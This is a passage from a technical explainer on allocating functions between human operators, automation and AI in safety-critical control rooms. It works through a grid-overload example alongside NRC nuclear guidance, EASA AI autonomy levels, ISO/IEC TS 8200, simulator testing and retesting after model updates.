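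The 15 minutes are the sum of the steps in the transfer. Suppose nearly all operators can work out the situation in 9 minutes, choose and check an action in 4 more, and switch the equipment in 2. The controller needs the last 5 of the line's 20 minutes, so the operator can finish only if the AI hands over as soon as the overload starts. If the AI fails 8 minutes later, the operator has only 7 of the 15 minutes needed before the controller acts. The line stays safe, but the company has to pay for power from somewhere else. Designers could make this rarer by having the AI's data checked when a forecast first shows the overload, perhaps an hour ahead.

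Writing the table also shows that its columns do not cover the case where the AI becomes unreliable while the operator is busy. In that case, the table assigns all three overloads to the operator, who has time to relieve only one. The controller has to deal with the other two. The designers could accept this or keep a second operator on call.

Huang and colleagues sort triggers by whether they concern the operator, the system, the task or the environment. The table has no environmental trigger, although a heatwave would shorten the 20 minutes by reducing the current a line can carry.

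### How the US nuclear regulator reviews an allocation

In the United States, a company applying to build or modify a nuclear plant has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) how it has divided the work. NUREG-0711, an NRC guide whose third revision dates from 2012, describes what the agency's reviewers look for.

The applicant starts with a functional requirements analysis, which lists what the plant must do and breaks each function down into the processes and components that perform it. For example, keeping the plant safe requires removing heat from the reactor. One way to do this is "feed and bleed", in which pumps add cool water while hot water leaves through a relief valve.

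For each high-level function, the applicant then identifies its purpose and the readings that show when the plant needs it, whether it is available, running and achieving its purpose, and when it can stop. Answering the same questions for the grid example would show that the table has no entry for how the operator knows that a switching action has worked.

Function allocation comes next. The applicant assigns each function to one of five levels:

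- manual control
- shared operation, in which automation handles some aspects of the function
- operation by consent, in which automation takes over when staff direct it to
- operation by exception, in which automation runs the function except in predefined situations that need a person
- fully automatic control

The term "management by exception" can mislead because Dickerson and colleagues use it for level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the operator chooses the exceptions as they arise. Under the NRC's definition, the designers choose them beforehand.

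The applicant also has to give a technical basis for each allocation. One reason to automate a task is that it must be done within seconds of a pump stopping. Reasons to give a task to a person include the need for judgement and the need to keep operators involved, either to prevent boredom or to prepare them to take over. Good results with the same division at an earlier plant also count. Relying on past results is sensible for proven equipment, but a good record with older machines does not show that the same division is best with AI.

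Besides checking each function, reviewers ask whether the allocation includes the work of monitoring the automation and taking over from it, and they consider everything one person has to do at once. The grid operator's duties look reasonable in each column of the table, but together they look unreasonable when the AI fails during a busy period.

For important human actions, the NRC compares the time available with the time the operator needs. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave in the accident. The applicant estimates the time needed from a written sequence of actions, which has to include diagnosis and may use only alarms and displays that would still work. The estimate also includes the time to call in any extra staff the response needs. The applicant then adds a margin and justifies its size. The grid example would fail this test, because the operator's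 15 minutes leave no margin before the controller acts.

The NRC also warns against relying too much on measures such as procedures and training to compensate for weaknesses in a plant's design. By the same reasoning, the grid company should not remove the conventional controller on the grounds that operators can always take over.

### 10 CFR Part 53

NUREG-0711 is a guide for reviewers, but the NRC's newer reactor licensing rules, 10 CFR Part 53, make function allocation a legal requirement. The NRC completed these rules in March 2026 (Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). They took effect on 29 April, but applicants can still choose the older rules (Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026).

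In the online edition of US federal regulations, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to describe how they assign safety functions to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent safety characteristics. This wider list of parties, proposed in the October 2024 draft, is now law. In the tube-rupture example, the natural circulation that cools the core would need its own entry. A related section, eCFR's *Design requirements*, requires designers to use the allocation while they design the plant, rather than just write it up afterwards.

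Applicants must also submit a concept of operations, which describes who does what in normal running, emergencies, maintenance and testing. Their staffing plan depends on whether the plant relies on operators to limit the effects of an accident. If it does, the applicant must justify the number of operators with human factors analyses. If it doesn't, the applicant still needs enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continuously and to ensure that someone is always responsible.

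In both kinds of plant, the operators must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from where they are. An engineer must also be available to help with any situation that procedures and training do not cover. In the earlier feedwater example, this engineer would be the named person for the "unknown" state.

The rule specifies what an allocation must describe, but not how to choose between two acceptable ones. Under interim staff guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, reviewers should concentrate on the parts of a design that matter most for risk and that make it hard for people to act correctly. The NRC could not accept applications before the end of April, so little is known yet about how it will judge an allocation that includes AI.

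### The staff review and the gap for adaptive automation

The research behind the allocation part of NUREG-0711 dates from the early 1980s, so Dickerson and colleagues looked for later work that could support an update. They screened the titles of 8,729 sources and kept 123 after several more rounds of screening and a search of reference lists.

| Type of method | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | 48 | 39% |
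| Mixed | 33 | 27% |
| Quantitative | 30 | 24% |
| Not classified | 12 | 10% |

Qualitative methods describe possible divisions of work without measuring anything, so they can help a designer specify who performs a function, but not the threshold for a trigger or the time for a transfer. The quantitative methods usually included measurements, often from simulations. In one, software first divided an assembly job between a worker and a robot according to how demanding each task was. It then tracked the worker's speed and errors, and gave the robot more tasks until the worker recovered. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than qualitative ones.

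Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop. All 111 preferred dynamic to static allocation, and most favoured letting the operator decide when automation starts. They disagreed about whether to trigger automation by measuring the operator or the task. The sources also overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation.

Dickerson and colleagues' search method limits what this agreement can prove. They skipped the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 sources, including those for broad topics such as function allocation itself, and relied on reference lists to recover what they had missed. They also left out research on driving because it differs too much from running a nuclear plant. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removes the field with the most measurements of how long people take to regain control.

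Dickerson and colleagues also repeat an earlier finding that the NRC's guidance is insufficient for adaptive automation. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) give the details in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*. They checked whether a reviewer could use each relevant guideline in NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700, the NRC's guide to control room displays and controls, to judge an adaptive system. They call each division of roles that such a system can switch to a "configuration".

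| What the reviewer has to judge | What the guidance offered |
|---|---|
| Whether the design needs adaptive automation | Only fixed levels to choose from |
| The operator's overall role | An assumption that the role does not change |
| How many configurations there should be | Nothing |
| How long each configuration should last | A warning that switching has a mental cost, but no length |
| Which kind of trigger to use | Nothing |
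| Where to set the trigger's threshold | The same general warning |
| Whether designers should define the roles in advance | Advice to do so, without the case for more flexibility |
| Whether operators can monitor the system and notice its failures | Mostly enough |

A reviewer of the grid assistant could therefore check whether the display shows which of the four states is active, but would have no standard for deciding whether three waiting overloads is the right threshold or whether four states are too many. The research report by Higgins and colleagues does not bind the NRC, and the gap remained when Dickerson and colleagues wrote five years later.

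The gap also affects less ambitious systems. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, warn that computerised procedures that adapt during use could significantly affect safety by changing operators' performance.

### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI mainly by the role it leaves to people. The table combines the levels in a conference paper by EASA (2026) with the finer steps in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article.

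| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assists a person, for instance with information | Person |
| 1B | Supports a person's decisions | Person |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates or collaborates with a person, and takes some decisions or actions automatically | Shared, with a person overseeing the AI |
| 3A | Decides and acts | AI, but a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | AI, and nobody can override it |

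Level 0 covers AI that gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision. On this scale, the grid assistant would be at level 1B normally and level 2 when the operator is busy. Designers should test an assistant like this to the standard of the highest level it can reach, even if it usually operates at a lower one.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI. A tool might need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. But the experiments on automation bias showed that a person who sees the AI's answer before checking it may not be independent in practice. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

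None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation law. EASA's plan for this work, in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from pilot licensing to drones.

Level 3 is at an even earlier stage. On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI. The draft extends EASA's technical guidance to operations where the person is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still has to consolidate the text. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050.

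Several rows of an allocation table change when nobody is on board. If no one can take over, the fallback has to be another machine or a state that the aircraft can reach by itself. If a remote person can take over, the time allowed has to cover the same delays that Waymo's remote assistants face. EASA lists "who remains responsible" in such cases as a question for regulators to ask, but does not answer it.

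The European Cockpit Association objects to the direction as well as the details. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. It also pointed out that an AI may stop answering at the edge of its operational design domain, or invent an answer without warning. An invented answer is harder to plan for, because a transfer of control cannot start until something detects the failure.

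### Guidance beyond nuclear power and aviation

Designers in other industries can start from ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how to observe a system's state, how control passes between parties, what resources the transfer takes, how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify all this. ISO and IEC publish technical specifications on subjects that are not yet ready for a full standard. This one applies to all kinds of AI systems, so designers still have to choose their own times and thresholds.

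*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is closer to the grid example. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for organisations that use AI with operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

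Reliability analysis tends to miss that an attacker can choose when the AI fails and could disable the fallback at the same time. The grid company should add suspected tampering to its triggers and keep the conventional controller off the AI's network. Otherwise, one intrusion could affect both columns of the table at once.

### Testing in a simulator

Once the table is complete, designers can test each entry by causing failures in a simulator. The NRC suggests choosing failures from the records of earlier plants. For the grid assistant, engineers could remove some of its data, feed it a slowly drifting measurement, make it propose a plausible but harmful action, or disable it while the operator still has three overloads to handle.

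The engineers then time each step, from the failure to the alert, from the alert to the operator's first action, and from that action until the line is safe. They should keep timing after the first action because the operator needs 15 minutes to finish. They should also record trials in which nobody noticed the failure, because leaving those out would make the average transfer time look shorter than it is.

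Trials with skilled operators are expensive, so engineers usually run few of them. Suppose 12 operators each take over once and all finish in time. At 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 22% of such takeovers would fail. To show that at least 95% succeed, engineers would need 59 trials without a failure, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule described earlier. They can reuse operators to reach that number, but people who have just practised one takeover will expect the next.

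Simplified simulators can provide more data. Dickerson and colleagues describe Rancor, a reduced digital control room that can run at different levels of automation, and HUNTER, a companion model that rapidly simulates human performance. Tasks on such simulators mostly involve practised skills or following rules, which people without plant experience can do much as operators do. Designers can therefore compare many divisions of work cheaply and test the best few with real crews.

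This shortcut works least well for the most difficult transfers. An operator who takes over from a failed AI often has to diagnose a problem that no procedure covers, and these simulators leave out that kind of task, so it still requires full-scale trials with trained staff. The US Missile Defense Agency trains control room staff on a system identical to the operational one because they may never use the real controls.

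Adaptive systems need more tests because each change between states is a separate event to test. Four states allow 12 different changes, since each can lead to three others. Two functions with four states each have 16 combinations and 240 changes between them, some of which involve both functions at once. Designers can keep testing manageable by allowing fewer states, blocking changes that serve no purpose, and fixing thresholds in advance so that the same conditions always produce the same change. There is no accepted method for deciding which of the remaining changes engineers can safely leave untested.

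### Checking against operating data and retesting after updates

Once the system is in use, its records can show whether the table was right. For each change of state, the grid company should log the trigger, the time, the person who took over, how long it took and the result. It should also log cases in which a trigger should have acted but did not. Finding these usually requires searching past overloads by hand.

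Suppose the table assumes that no more than 5% of transfers take longer than 15 minutes. If 3 of the first 20 do, the assumption could still be correct, because a 5% rate would produce at least that many late transfers about 8% of the time. If 5 of the 20 are late, the company should allow more time or return the function to the controller sooner, because a 5% rate would produce at least that many less than once in 300 times. Twenty transfers might take years to collect, so simulator trials have to continue in the meantime.

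Operators' own notes are evidence as well. The NRC asks applicants who modify a control room to look for notes and other memory aids that operators have added to the old equipment, since these suggest that it did not fully meet their needs. Finding a handwritten list of situations in which the AI should not be trusted would be a trigger worth adding.

When an AI model is updated, someone has to decide which tests to repeat. EASA's proposal would bar safety-related AI from learning while in use. Engineers would train each new version separately and introduce it through a documented change, so that they know which version was running at any time. The NRC expects applicants to revise the allocation when a modification is likely to change who performs functions important to safety, and to consider how this affects the staff's other work.

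For the grid assistant, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same 50,000 past overloads. If the versions propose different actions in 2% of them, experts have 1,000 cases to review, which takes about four working weeks at ten minutes each. This comparison finds changes in the AI's behaviour, but not mistakes that both versions make. The engineers also have to check the triggers again, because a new version may exceed its limits in different conditions or produce different confidence estimates.

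Replaying old cases cannot show how operators will respond to the new version. If the new version explains its proposals more persuasively, operators may catch fewer of its errors, even if it makes no more than before. The company therefore needs new simulator trials with injected errors, but it has no accepted method for deciding how many trials to run or how much of the evidence from the old version still counts. Until one exists, the cautious choice is to return the assistant to its normal state, in which the operator approves every action, and to restore its authority to switch only after the new version has passed the trials.
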